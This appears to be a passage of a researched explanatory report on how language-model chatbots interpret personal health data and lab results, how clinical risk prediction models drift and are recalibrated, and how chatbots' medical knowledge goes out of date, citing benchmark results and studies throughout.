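| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 72.9% | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 53.5% | 34.7% |

Most models were better at explaining what a pattern means than at finding it. GPT-5.4 scored 28 points higher on calculation questions when it could run the calculations in Python. Giving it charts instead of numbers lowered its overall score to below 37%.

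Some models also seemed to answer from general knowledge instead of the person's data. GPT-5.4 judged the strength of a link correctly 63% of the time when the two measurements were related almost by definition, such as steps and active calories. Its accuracy fell to 15% for equally strong links that could be found only in the data, such as one between resting heart rate and stress. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 90% on both kinds of link.

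These scores don't measure how often chatbots make mistakes in ordinary use. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) argues that existing tests rest on assumptions that don't match how people experience tracking their health. WearableQA, for example, excludes ambiguous patterns so that every question has one right answer, but with real data the right answer is often that there is no clear pattern.

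In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) to explain days on which a student's sleep, activity or mood was unusual. A language model checked each of the 14,922 explanations for 16 ways of claiming more than the data supported, and found slightly more than two per explanation on average. The models usually described the unusual day correctly, but then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without evidence.

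Telling the models to stay within the data reduced these failures by 37% to 42%, depending on the set of students. Giving them more data helped less consistently, and GPT-5-nano's overreach rose slightly in all three sets. Hedging with a phrase like "this may reflect stress" didn't solve the problem, because the data may not support even a cautious guess. Larger models may do better, but users are unlikely to notice the error, since nearly everyone can remember something stressful about a bad day.

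### Laboratory results and the advice that follows

In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a hospital team in Hangzhou gave the models blood-count reports from 100 real patients with blood diseases. They ran the test in Chinese through the programming interface on August 11, 2025. GPT-5's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 93% of cases, DeepSeek R1's in 92% and Grok 4's in 89%. When the prompts left out the doctor's initial suspicion, which they had included in the first test, accuracy fell to 79%, 77% and 72% respectively.

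The lower figures are more relevant to someone reading results at home before speaking to a doctor. They may still be too high, because the prompts included examination findings and the team excluded patients with normal or subtle results. GPT-5 also invented information in 12 of its answers about the analyser's automatic alerts, a part of the report that few patients could check.

In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) report better results for newer models, which they tested on 100 textbook cases through the chatbots' consumer websites. ChatGPT-5.2's diagnosis fully matched the reference answer in 88% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro's in 84% and DeepSeek-V3.2's in 82%. Raters found advice that was clearly unsafe or clearly contradicted guidelines in 2% of ChatGPT's answers, 4% of Gemini's and 5% of DeepSeek's. Textbook cases contain the facts a student needs, and the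 models may have seen the book in training.

People also want more than a diagnosis. Scientific American describes a 77-year-old woman who asked Claude to explain an imaging result and felt better prepared for her appointment. Neither laboratory study measured that benefit.

A model can read a record correctly and still give flawed advice. In Sayres and colleagues' study, a user asked about possible bronchitis. Gemini found a history of blood clots and a prescription for the combined contraceptive pill, and used both as reasons to see a clinician. It didn't point out that prescribing the pill to someone with a history of clots was itself a concern, since the pill raises the risk of clots. When asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini considered only the conditions already in the record and didn't clearly tell the user to get a diagnosis.

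### How Google's raters judge these answers

Winslow and colleagues developed SHARP, a framework for rating responses on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. Eighteen raters without clinical training judged everything except safety, answering questions such as whether the response used the person's stored data correctly. Fifteen physicians and scientists, some of them Google employees, judged safety and agreement with medical consensus. They had to assume that the user would believe the answer and act on it, then rate how severe and how likely any harm would be.

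The published rater results measure how well the raters agreed, not how often the chatbot was wrong. The team used Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Among the non-clinical raters, median agreement was 0.05 without detailed guidelines and 0.75 with them. But guidelines alone didn't always produce consistent ratings. In a separate comparison, raters with guidelines but no training reached 0.22, while those who also practised on examples and got feedback reached 0.80.

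Sayres and colleagues later used SHARP to score answers. On the same sample, the automated rater gave helpfulness scores of 0.85 for answers with the short summary and 0.95 for those with full notes, while the clinicians gave 0.53 and 0.49. A company that relied on the automated scores would overestimate how helpful both sets of answers were and see an advantage for full notes that the clinicians didn't find.

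### Safeguards

A chatbot could tell the woman in the earlier example, "Your heart risk is 10%." A safer answer would be, "Of 100 people with readings like yours, about 10 have a heart attack within ten years. This estimate comes from a model built on data from US adults aged 40 to 79 and uses your cholesterol result from March 2024."

The date lets her notice that she has had a newer test. Showing the source value beside it, with a link to the original record, would also help her catch a copying error. The ten-year period keeps her from reading the figure as this year's risk, and she can see from the description of the population whether the model was built on people like her. These details give her or her doctor a way to question the score, though they don't improve it.

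Software outside the language model should calculate the number. GPT-5.4 did better with Python, which supports this, although even then it got 29% of the questions wrong. The models in *FHIR-AgentBench* sometimes fetched the right data but then wrote faulty code, so for a standard risk score, a fixed formula that developers have tested in advance is safer than code the model writes during the conversation.

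Before the user sees the answer, another program can compare every number, unit, date and time span in it with the values used to write it. This would catch a wrong time span, such as "10% this year", but not a 10% risk described as "nothing to worry about", so the product also needs fixed wording for each range of risk. Claims about causes that the data don't support are harder to catch because they contain no number to compare. Zhu and colleagues recommend separating what the device measured from what the model inferred. "You slept five hours, two fewer than usual" would then appear apart from any suggestion about stress.

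## How risk prediction models lose accuracy and how updating restores it

A risk prediction model calculates the same risk from the same patient data every year, even as patients, treatments and measurements change. After a few years its probabilities may be much too high or too low, even if it still ranks people correctly by risk. Developers can often fix this by changing one or two numbers in the model, which takes far less data than building a new one. But an update can also make a model worse, particularly when the new data are sparse or nothing has changed.

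### Why the probabilities go wrong first

Suppose a ten-year-old formula estimates one man's risk of a heart attack at 20% and another's at 10%. Better treatment has since cut everyone's risk by about 40%, so their real risks are now about 12% and 6%. The formula still ranks the two men correctly, so its discrimination is unchanged, but its calibration is now poor because it overestimates both risks.

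Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, distinguish three kinds of change that can spoil a model:

- **The patients change.** A clinic sees older people than before, but a 60-year-old with a given set of test results has the same risk as ever.
- **The event rate changes.** Risk rises or falls for everyone, as in the example above.
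- **The associations change.** A fact such as high blood pressure comes to matter more or less than it did.

Risk formulas leave out some relevant facts, so they can lose accuracy when the patients change. For example, an older clinic population may also be frailer in ways the formula doesn't account for.

Some heart-risk models have become less accurate as event rates fell. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a cardiovascular model increasingly overestimated risk over time, which fits the falling rate of heart disease in UK primary care, though the error was not large. EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of death after heart surgery, did worse. It quickly became outdated as surgical results improved, but its successor did not appear until 2012, some 13 years after the original, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction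 models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021). For people with diabetes, statins and newer drugs can make older heart-risk tools inaccurate in the same way, according to *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*.

A risk model can lose accuracy when the way patients are measured changes. If a laboratory switches to a cholesterol test that reads slightly higher, the model will raise everyone's predicted risk although nobody's health has changed. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical systems already in use, linked loss of calibration more strongly to missing or late data than to changes in the patients. In those systems, calibration also worsened earlier and more than discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. A hospital that monitors only discrimination could therefore miss the problem for a long time.

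A model can even be out of date on the day of its release. Jenkins and colleagues note that if researchers build a model on five years of data and the event rate rises steadily throughout, the model will be calibrated to the middle of that period.

### Correcting the probabilities with one or two numbers

The simplest repair, recalibration, leaves the formula alone and adjusts its output:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

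The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and its logit is about −2.2. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0. Working with logits keeps every corrected probability between 0 and 100%, whereas adding or subtracting percentage points could push some outside that range.

In an *intercept correction*, *b* stays at 1 and only *a* changes. Analysts choose the value of *a* that makes the average corrected probability equal the event rate in recent data. Suppose a model tells a group of people that their risk is 10%, but only 6% of them have the event:

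$$a = \text{logit}(0.06) - \text{logit}(0.10) \approx -2.75 + 2.20 = -0.55$$

The same correction then applies to everyone else. If the old model predicted a 20% risk for someone, the logit is −1.39. Adding −0.55 gives −1.94, which converts to a risk of about 12.6%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes about 36%. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, about 0.57.

This correction assumes that the model is wrong in the same way at every level of risk. If 20% of the people given a 20% risk do have the event, the correction will make their estimates worse. Analysts therefore need to compare predicted and observed rates at several levels of risk, and sometimes change *b* as well.

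An *intercept-and-slope correction* estimates both *a* and *b*. Suppose the event happens to 8% of people whose predicted risk was 5%, and to 34% of people whose predicted risk was 40%. The old model's predictions are too spread out, because the low one is too low and the high one is too high. Changing *a* alone can't fix this, because it moves both predictions in the same direction. With *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 0.7, the corrected predictions are about 8% and 34%. A value of *b* below 1 pulls predictions closer together, and a value above 1 spreads them out.

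As long as *b* is positive, neither correction changes anyone's place in the ranking. Recalibration requires only the old predictions and the outcomes, so hospitals can take part without sharing full patient records. Recalibration can fix large errors. Elayan and colleagues cite an American intensive-care model that predicted more than twice as many deaths among Japanese patients as occurred, and improved after it was recalibrated with Japanese data.

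### Changing the model itself

Because recalibration can't fix a poor ranking, developers sometimes have to change the formula.

*Refitting* keeps the same inputs but re-estimates all their weights from new data. This can correct for a change in how much each input matters. In Elayan and colleagues' simulations, intercept correction performed poorly after such a change. Refitting on new data alone ignores the old data, so it needs many recent events.

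*Adding inputs* helps when something new, such as a vaccine, starts to affect risk. The developers of QRISK, a British calculator of the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, added inputs when they replaced QRISK2 with QRISK3.

*Bayesian updating* combines the old weights with the new data, giving more influence to whichever is more certain. For a single weight *w*, in the simplest case, the calculation is

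$$w_{\text{updated}} = \frac{\lambda w_{\text{old}}/s_{\text{old}}^2 + w_{\text{new}}/s_{\text{new}}^2}{\lambda/s_{\text{old}}^2 + 1/s_{\text{new}}^2}$$

where each *s* is a standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The number λ is a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of older data. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, say it is typically close to 1.

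Suppose the old model gives a risk factor a weight of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.1. The estimate from the new data alone is 0.3, with a larger standard error of 0.2. With no forgetting (λ = 1), the updated weight is 0.62. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.57. Refitting on the new data alone would have moved the weight to 0.3, perhaps only because the new sample was unusual.

*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends making the smallest update that removes the detectable error, then checking it on new data. New data are needed because an update will always look good on the data used to fit it. For example, an intercept correction makes the average prediction exactly match the event rate in those data, but it may not match next year's rate.

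### What the earlier comparisons found

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compares five strategies using a model that predicts the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant. The researchers built the model from 2,853 US patients who had transplants from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. Among the 10,948 patients who had transplants from 2010 to 2015, only 13.2% died within a year, so the original model predicted too many deaths. The researchers then updated the model every quarter with the latest quarter's patients and tested each version on the next quarter's patients.

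The table below gives the results. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The AUC measures discrimination, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope is the value of *b* still needed to correct the predictions, ideally 1.

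| Strategy, every quarter | Numbers estimated per update | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Correct the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Correct intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Let a statistical test choose | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit everything | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

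Refitting every quarter gave the same Brier score as leaving the model unchanged, and it ranked patients worse. Each quarter had only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 numbers. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that was one of the model's inputs, so those quarters' data contained no information about that input's weight. When the team refitted every two years instead, using all the data from those two years, refitting almost caught up, with a Brier score of 0.114 and an AUC of 0.601.

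The statistical test determined whether the model was left alone, recalibrated or refitted. It led to 12 updates instead of 24, which matters if each new version needs approval or has to reach many clinics. But five of the 12 were full refits on samples too small to support them.

This comparison probably makes all the updates look better than they would be in practice. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but one-year survival isn't known until a year has passed, so anyone updating the model in real time would have had to use older data. The delay is much longer for a calculator of ten-year risk.

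Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) used simulated patients in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, so the researchers knew exactly what had changed. When the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year, or rose from 5% to 8%, every kind of updating gave better calibration than none, and quarterly updates did better than a single one. Intercept correction was about as good as the more complex methods.

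Intercept correction did less well after the researchers introduced a new treatment. They measured the calibration intercept, which is roughly the value of *a* still needed to correct the predictions. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. In the simulation with new patients each month, the intercept reached −1.18 without updating. Quarterly intercept correction kept it between −0.25 and −0.33. Refitting and Bayesian updating, which could add the treatment as an input, kept it within 0.02 of zero. In a harder version, where the treatment also went to people with a particular illness, there were often too few events to refit the model, but Bayesian updating still performed well. Refitting worked in only 5% of the simulated datasets in the first quarter after the treatment arrived and in 32% two quarters later.

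Results on real data were much more mixed. The team built a model of the risk of catching and dying from COVID-19, using the records of a million UK adults, and updated it roughly every three months. After an intercept correction based on August to October 2020, the model severely underestimated deaths in the winter wave. Its calibration intercept was 3.16, which implies roughly 20 times as many deaths as predicted, compared with only 0.56 without any update. The refitted and Bayesian versions were almost perfectly calibrated that winter, probably because they also used local infection rates. In the next period, however, the original model had the best calibration. Updating a model to fit recent data helps only if conditions in the near future are similar.

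The best evidence for updating a model in response to monitoring comes from *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022). The study tested a model that predicted kidney injury after heart catheterisation, using 90,295 procedures at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019. The original model overestimated the risk, with 75 injuries for every 100 it predicted. Retraining the model every year, five times in all, raised this to 94. Using monitoring to decide when and how to update the model led to one retraining and two recalibrations, and resulted in 101 injuries for every 100 predicted.

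The hospitals used this model to judge their own quality. Because it predicted too many injuries, most of the 18 regions seemed to be doing better than expected. Both updated versions showed 16 regions performing as expected and two doing increasingly worse than expected.

### Two tests from 2026

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, tested one unchanged score over eight years. They built it from the 2015 wave of a US school survey, using 14 items such as bullying, sleep and alcohol use, and applied it to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 waves. Its ability to rank students by risk barely changed, with an AUC between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated risk in three of the four later waves. For every 100 attempts the score predicted, students reported about 83 in 2017, 92 in 2019, 102 in 2021 and 90 in 2023.

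The causes partly cancelled each other out. Students' answers in 2023 indicated more risk than in 2015, which raised the average prediction by 1.9 percentage points. But students who gave the same answers were less likely to report an attempt than in 2015, which lowered the actual rate by about one point. The overall rate of attempts still rose, so a developer who looked only at that rate might have raised the score's probabilities when they needed to be lowered.

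Ma and colleagues then tried each kind of update with different amounts of new data. With 250 new records, which typically contained 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Intercept correction did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 records, intercept correction met the team's standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000 records it did so in at least 92%. Of three newer models, which the team built on one survey and applied to the next, only one met the standard.

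This is good evidence about updating but weak evidence about predicting suicide attempts. Students reported their risk factors and any attempts in the past year on the same questionnaire, so the study did not test the score on future attempts. The share of sampled students who took part also fell from 60% in 2015 to 35% in 2023, which may account for some of the apparent drift.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among much sicker people, using 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, Poland, between 2010 and 2020. The researchers divided the admissions into five periods, fitted a model to the earlier ones and tested it on the next. The model distinguished patients who died from those who survived about as well in new periods (average AUC 0.772) as in the data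 used to fit it (0.769). But it overestimated deaths in the last period, predicting that 44.4% of patients would die in intensive care when 40.5% did.

The team calls this "level" drift, as opposed to "structural" drift, in which the weights stop working. Testing each patient characteristic separately had suggested a more serious problem, because the link with death changed over time for 22 of the 48. High blood pressure, for instance, went from a sign of lower risk to a sign of slightly higher risk. The share of patients with a recorded diagnosis rose from 38% to 61%, so the diagnosis no longer identified the same kind of patient. The condition's effect on the body is unlikely to have reversed in a decade. Only six of the 22 changes remained after the researchers accounted separately for the other characteristics and for which hospitals were contributing.

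A developer who saw those 22 changes might have refitted the whole model, although correcting the intercept would probably have been enough. The number of units supplying data fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last, so some of the drop in mortality could reflect which hospitals remained.

### When an update makes the model worse

Every update replaces a known formula with an estimate, and the estimate contains chance error. In the worked example, suppose the 6% came from 15 events among 250 people. The standard error of *a* is then about

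$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{250 \times 0.06 \times 0.94}} \approx 0.27$$

so the plausible values of *a* run from about −1.1 to almost 0. The person told 20% might need to hear anything from 8% to nearly 20%. With 2,500 people and the same event rate, the range for *a* narrows to between −0.7 and −0.4.

Even a rough correction may improve a model that has drifted a long way, but correcting one that hasn't drifted can only add noise. Ma and colleagues saw this in 2021, when their score was already well calibrated and small updates made its calibration less dependable. In simulations with a constant event rate, Tanner and colleagues found that every updating method gave slightly worse calibration than leaving the model alone.

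*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) shows that recalibrating a model on few records can make its predictions less accurate. In simulations where each patient's true risk was known, intercept-and-slope recalibration on 100 local records increased one model's average error from about 1.5 percentage points to about 3.5. With 500 records, simple recalibration mostly did no harm to models of this kind, but it helped much only if the model was poor to begin with.

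If a team tries 20 updates to a model and keeps the one that scores best, that score is probably partly luck, which won't carry over to new patients. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this on five collections of datasets, most of them not clinical. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that looked better on the data used to choose them were no better on data held back from the start. The share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% when it was above two points.

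Sunaryono proposes a stricter rule, which uses one part of the data to choose an update and another to judge it. The rule accepts the update only if even a pessimistic estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. On 12 clinical tasks, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement fell from 20% to zero under this rule. A rule this strict is also likely to reject some updates that would have helped. That is reasonable when the current model works tolerably well, but less so when it is badly wrong.

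The last problem arises when people act on the predictions, and more data won't solve it. Doctors consider statins for patients whose QRISK score is above 10%. Suppose an accurate calculator gives a woman a 12% risk, she starts a statin, and the drug lowers her risk to 9%. If most women like her do the same, the records will show an event rate of 9% for this group, and a routine recalibration will lower the calculator's estimate to match. The next such woman will fall below the threshold and may not get a statin, although her risk without one is still 12%.

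The original model was right about untreated patients, but the records make it look as if it overestimated risk. Monitoring would therefore flag the model as inaccurate, and updating it would remove the warning that had been preventing heart attacks. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, the study plan for an algorithm called T-MACS, predicts that using the algorithm will change which patients have the outcome and how their test results relate to it. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) raises the same concern about hospitals that continually learn from their own records. Neither measures how much error this causes. To guard against it, developers need to know who received treatment because of a prediction, and to decide whether the model should estimate risk with or without treatment.

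### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

The strongest case for frequent scheduled updates comes from a children's emergency department in Perth, Australia. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated using a model for five years to predict which children the hospital would admit. They added up the probabilities each day to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, and compared the forecast with the number of admissions.

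| Retraining | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 2.7 |
| Yearly | 4.1 |
| Never | 7.7 |

By 2024, the model without retraining was wrong by 10.6 beds a day and the model retrained weekly by 1.8. Monthly retraining did not differ significantly from weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. The AUC of the model without retraining fell from 0.852 to 0.799, so in this case it also became worse at ranking patients by risk.

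This seems to contradict the lung-transplant study, in which frequent refitting did badly. The main difference is probably how quickly data arrived. The Perth hospital saw about 187 children a day and soon knew which ones it had admitted. The transplant registry added about 456 patients a quarter, and their outcomes were not known for a year. A schedule that suits one model can therefore make another less accurate. The Perth team compared only fixed schedules and suggests also testing a model that is retrained when its error rises.

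Davis and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that monitoring gave better calibration with fewer updates. But they studied one model in one health system, and monitoring has its own difficulties. A hospital that tests a model repeatedly will eventually get a false alarm by chance. In *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), running ten tests at the usual 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%, and using a stricter 0.5% level for each test brought it down to 3%. A test that pools all the data since launch can also be slow to detect recent drift, because years of good predictions dilute a few bad months. Restarting the test with new data every month or quarter avoids this but leaves less data for each test.

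An alarm can be statistically reliable but unimportant. With enough patients, a test can detect that a model predicts a 10.2% risk when the true risk is 10.0%, a difference that wouldn't change anyone's treatment. Ma and colleagues advise deciding in advance how much error is acceptable, based on what people will do with the score. In a small sample, a problem may raise no alarm because there were too few events to detect it.

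For most health models, the sensible compromise is to check calibration on a fixed schedule and after any known change, such as a new laboratory test. Developers would then update the model only if the error is large enough to affect decisions, starting with the intercept. If a model receives thousands of new outcomes a month, they can reasonably update it on a fixed schedule instead. Ten-year risk models need an earlier signal, such as event rates over one or two years, because waiting for complete outcomes would delay every correction by a decade.

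There is also a case for sometimes keeping a model fixed, because Jenkins and colleagues point out that continual updating might not suit comparisons between hospitals, which need a common standard. But in the veterans' hospitals, keeping the old model too long hid the fact that two regions were falling behind. Updating all the hospitals' scores at the same time, and recalculating earlier years with the new version, would keep the comparison fair.

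### When a person's score changes overnight

People who use a risk calculator see only the result of an update. QRISK's developers update it every year, and Jenkins and colleagues noted in 2018 that patients' calculated risks then change abruptly, although their actual outcomes do not. If an update applied the correction from the worked example, a patient's score of 15% would drop to about 9%, below the 10% threshold for considering statins, even if their health and habits had not changed. One patient might credit a new diet for the drop, and another who had taken a statin for years might wonder whether they had ever needed it.

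Wearable companies change their algorithms too. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, began using a new sleep-tracking algorithm on February 24, 2025. In *Are you going to update my past data*, the company says it did not recalculate older nights, so users might see a shift in their sleep trends from that date, which it attributes to improved accuracy. Even if the new algorithm is more accurate, a chart that spans the date combines two different measurements, and a user who began a new bedtime routine that month can't tell which change caused the shift.

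Apple changed the labels for its Sleep Score in watchOS 26.2 to better match how people feel after a restless night. A score of 75 out of 100 went from "High" to "OK", according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 and watchOS 26.2 Update Sleep Score Ranges* (2025). 9to5Mac reported that Apple had not altered how the score itself works. AppleInsider warned that users might see their results shift immediately even though their sleep had not got worse.

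Like the heart-health grades that ChatGPT gave the Washington Post columnist, a sleep score can't be checked against an event. A company can compare its sleep-stage estimates with laboratory recordings, but it decides partly by judgment where "OK" ends and "High" begins.

A chatbot that explains these numbers can easily mistake a software change for a change in health, as ChatGPT did with the columnist's new watches. To prevent this, companies could store the algorithm's version with every reading and mark the date of each new version on the user's chart. They could also show the old and new scores side by side for a few weeks, so a person whose score fell from 80 to 72 could see that the old algorithm would still give them an 80.

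## How a chatbot's medical knowledge goes out of date

A language model's medical knowledge comes from text collected up to a certain date, the training cut-off, and doesn't include guideline changes made after it. Training stores this knowledge across billions of numbers, called weights, so developers can't update the advice on which drug to try second by changing a single number. By contrast, they can often recalibrate a risk prediction model by changing one or two. Even a recent cut-off doesn't fully solve the problem, because old advice stays in the training text alongside the advice that replaced it.

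### Why old advice survives

A statement that appears in thousands of documents usually influences a model more than one that appears in a few. A recommendation that stood for ten years appears in many textbooks, reviews, patient leaflets and forum posts, and people rarely go back to correct them. Its replacement may appear only in the new guideline and a few articles. Retracted papers cause a similar problem. The journal publishes a notice, but copies of the paper stay online, along with reviews and news stories that repeat its findings.

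Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how often models choose old advice. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about real changes to clinical guidelines. Each question offered the current advice, the old advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the old advice 15.1% and one of the two other wrong answers 2.9%. Most of its wrong choices were therefore advice that had once been right, whereas random guessing would have picked the other two wrong answers twice as often as the old advice. The older GPT-4o chose the current advice only 45.0% of the time, but it also chose the old advice half as often as GPT-5 (7.6%), because it answered "I don't know" to 36.7% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.

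Accuracy also fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cut-off. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer guidance appears less often in the training text. A cut-off of June 2025 therefore doesn't mean a model is reliable on everything published before then.

Models can also give answers that match guidelines published after their release. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 such cases for GPT-4o. Some of the new guidelines kept recommendations from earlier versions, and others recommended things that require no new knowledge, such as showing empathy. A high score on a new guideline is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what changed in it.

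Models are especially poor at attaching dates to advice. Guan and colleagues asked models whether an old and a new recommendation were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. A chatbot with this weakness can't reliably warn a user that its advice may be old. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system presents outdated guidance as confidently as settled knowledge.

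### One withdrawn recommendation

In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, the most common kind of bladder cancer. The 2025 version removed the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this change as an example of how outdated knowledge can harm patients, because following the 2024 advice could delay a better treatment or entry into a clinical trial.

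Suppose a patient whose earlier treatments have stopped working asks a chatbot what options remain. If the chatbot has no retrieval and its training text ended in mid-2024, the old recommendation is the latest one it has. If the text ended in early 2026, it probably includes both the old guideline and the one that dropped the drug, but also years of trial reports, reviews and news about the drug's approval. A removal is hard for a model to learn because a guideline that no longer mentions a drug adds little text about it. Doctors also use the drug for some breast cancers, so even recent articles describe it as an approved treatment. The chatbot may well list it as an option and explain accurately how it works.

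A chatbot with retrieval can get this right only if its search finds the 2025 guideline and passes on the relevant part. The model then has to follow that guideline instead of the 2024 one or an old review, which the same search may also have returned. If the search finds only the 2024 version, the patient gets the old advice with a real citation to a respected medical association.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these steps on its own. They collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations and, for each one, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers, but included everything clinically relevant about it in only 77.9%. Its answers were clinically correct 91.6%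 of the time, so about one in twelve was wrong even though the model had the new evidence.

The researchers studied the errors of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It fully incorporated 72.0% of removals but only 41.1% of replacements, where new advice takes the place of old. If that pattern holds for larger models, the change in the bladder cancer example is one of the easier kinds to incorporate once the search has found the new guideline. Old content stayed in the model's answers most often when a guideline changed how strongly it recommended something (10.7%) and least often when it added something new (3.0%).

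Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept old advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not clearly change how often it fully incorporated the change in recommendation. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers always supplied the old recommendation, while a search might return only the new one.

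### The women's health benchmark

*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for outdated advice. The 13 models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.0 Opus and several smaller ones, failed 69.2% of the time on questions about outdated guidance.

Seventeen experts, including physicians, pharmacists and researchers, wrote 345 questions for the benchmark, and one randomly chosen model answered each. The researchers kept only the 96 questions that the model got wrong. In 13 of these, the error was outdated guidance. All 13 models in the study then answered all 96 questions, so the 69.2% represents 117 failures in 169 answers to those 13 questions.

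Questions chosen because a chatbot has already failed them can't show how often chatbots fail in everyday use. In the first round, outdated guidance was the recorded error in 13 of 345 answers, or about 4%. That isn't an everyday rate either, because the experts were looking for weaknesses and Lumos AI, the company behind the benchmark, discarded some of the 143 failures they submitted. It removed duplicates, questions that weren't specific to women and errors it considered too minor.

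The scoring could also have made the models look better than they were. A single evaluator checked only whether each answer repeated the exact error that the experts had found in the first answer, so an answer with a different mistake passed. The benchmark does show that many models share the same outdated advice, so asking a second chatbot may not reveal the problem.

### Four ways to update the advice

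Developers can change what the model has learned or give it newer text when someone asks a question. The four main methods differ most in speed and in how they fail:

| Method | What it can fix | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer text | Any topic the new text covers | Usually months | Old text still outnumbers new |
| Editing stored facts | One fact at a time | Minutes to hours | Related answers may not change |
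| Searching the open web | Any topic with a page online | As soon as the search engine lists the page | Old, conflicting or false pages |
| Searching a curated, dated library | Topics the library covers | As soon as its editors add the document | Gaps, and editors who fall behind |

Of the four methods, only retraining can update many topics at once without anyone listing what has changed. But Guan and colleagues' results suggest that it works least well for the most recent guidelines, which are the reason to retrain. Developers can give newer documents more weight in training, though they first have to identify which older documents each one replaces.

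Researchers edit a stored fact by finding the weights that most affect how a model completes a sentence such as "The recommended starting dose is", and changing them so that the model gives the new dose. The edited model can still get related questions wrong. For example, a model edited to stop listing sacituzumab govitecan as a treatment for bladder cancer might answer a direct question about the drug correctly but still include it in a treatment plan.

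Many guideline changes also don't simply replace one fact with another. In Zeng and colleagues' collection, only a fifth of the changes are replacements, new thresholds, or new doses or schedules. Nearly a third are additions, and others change which patients a recommendation applies to. Editing may suit an urgent correction to a single dose, but updating a whole guideline would take many edits, each with its own checks.

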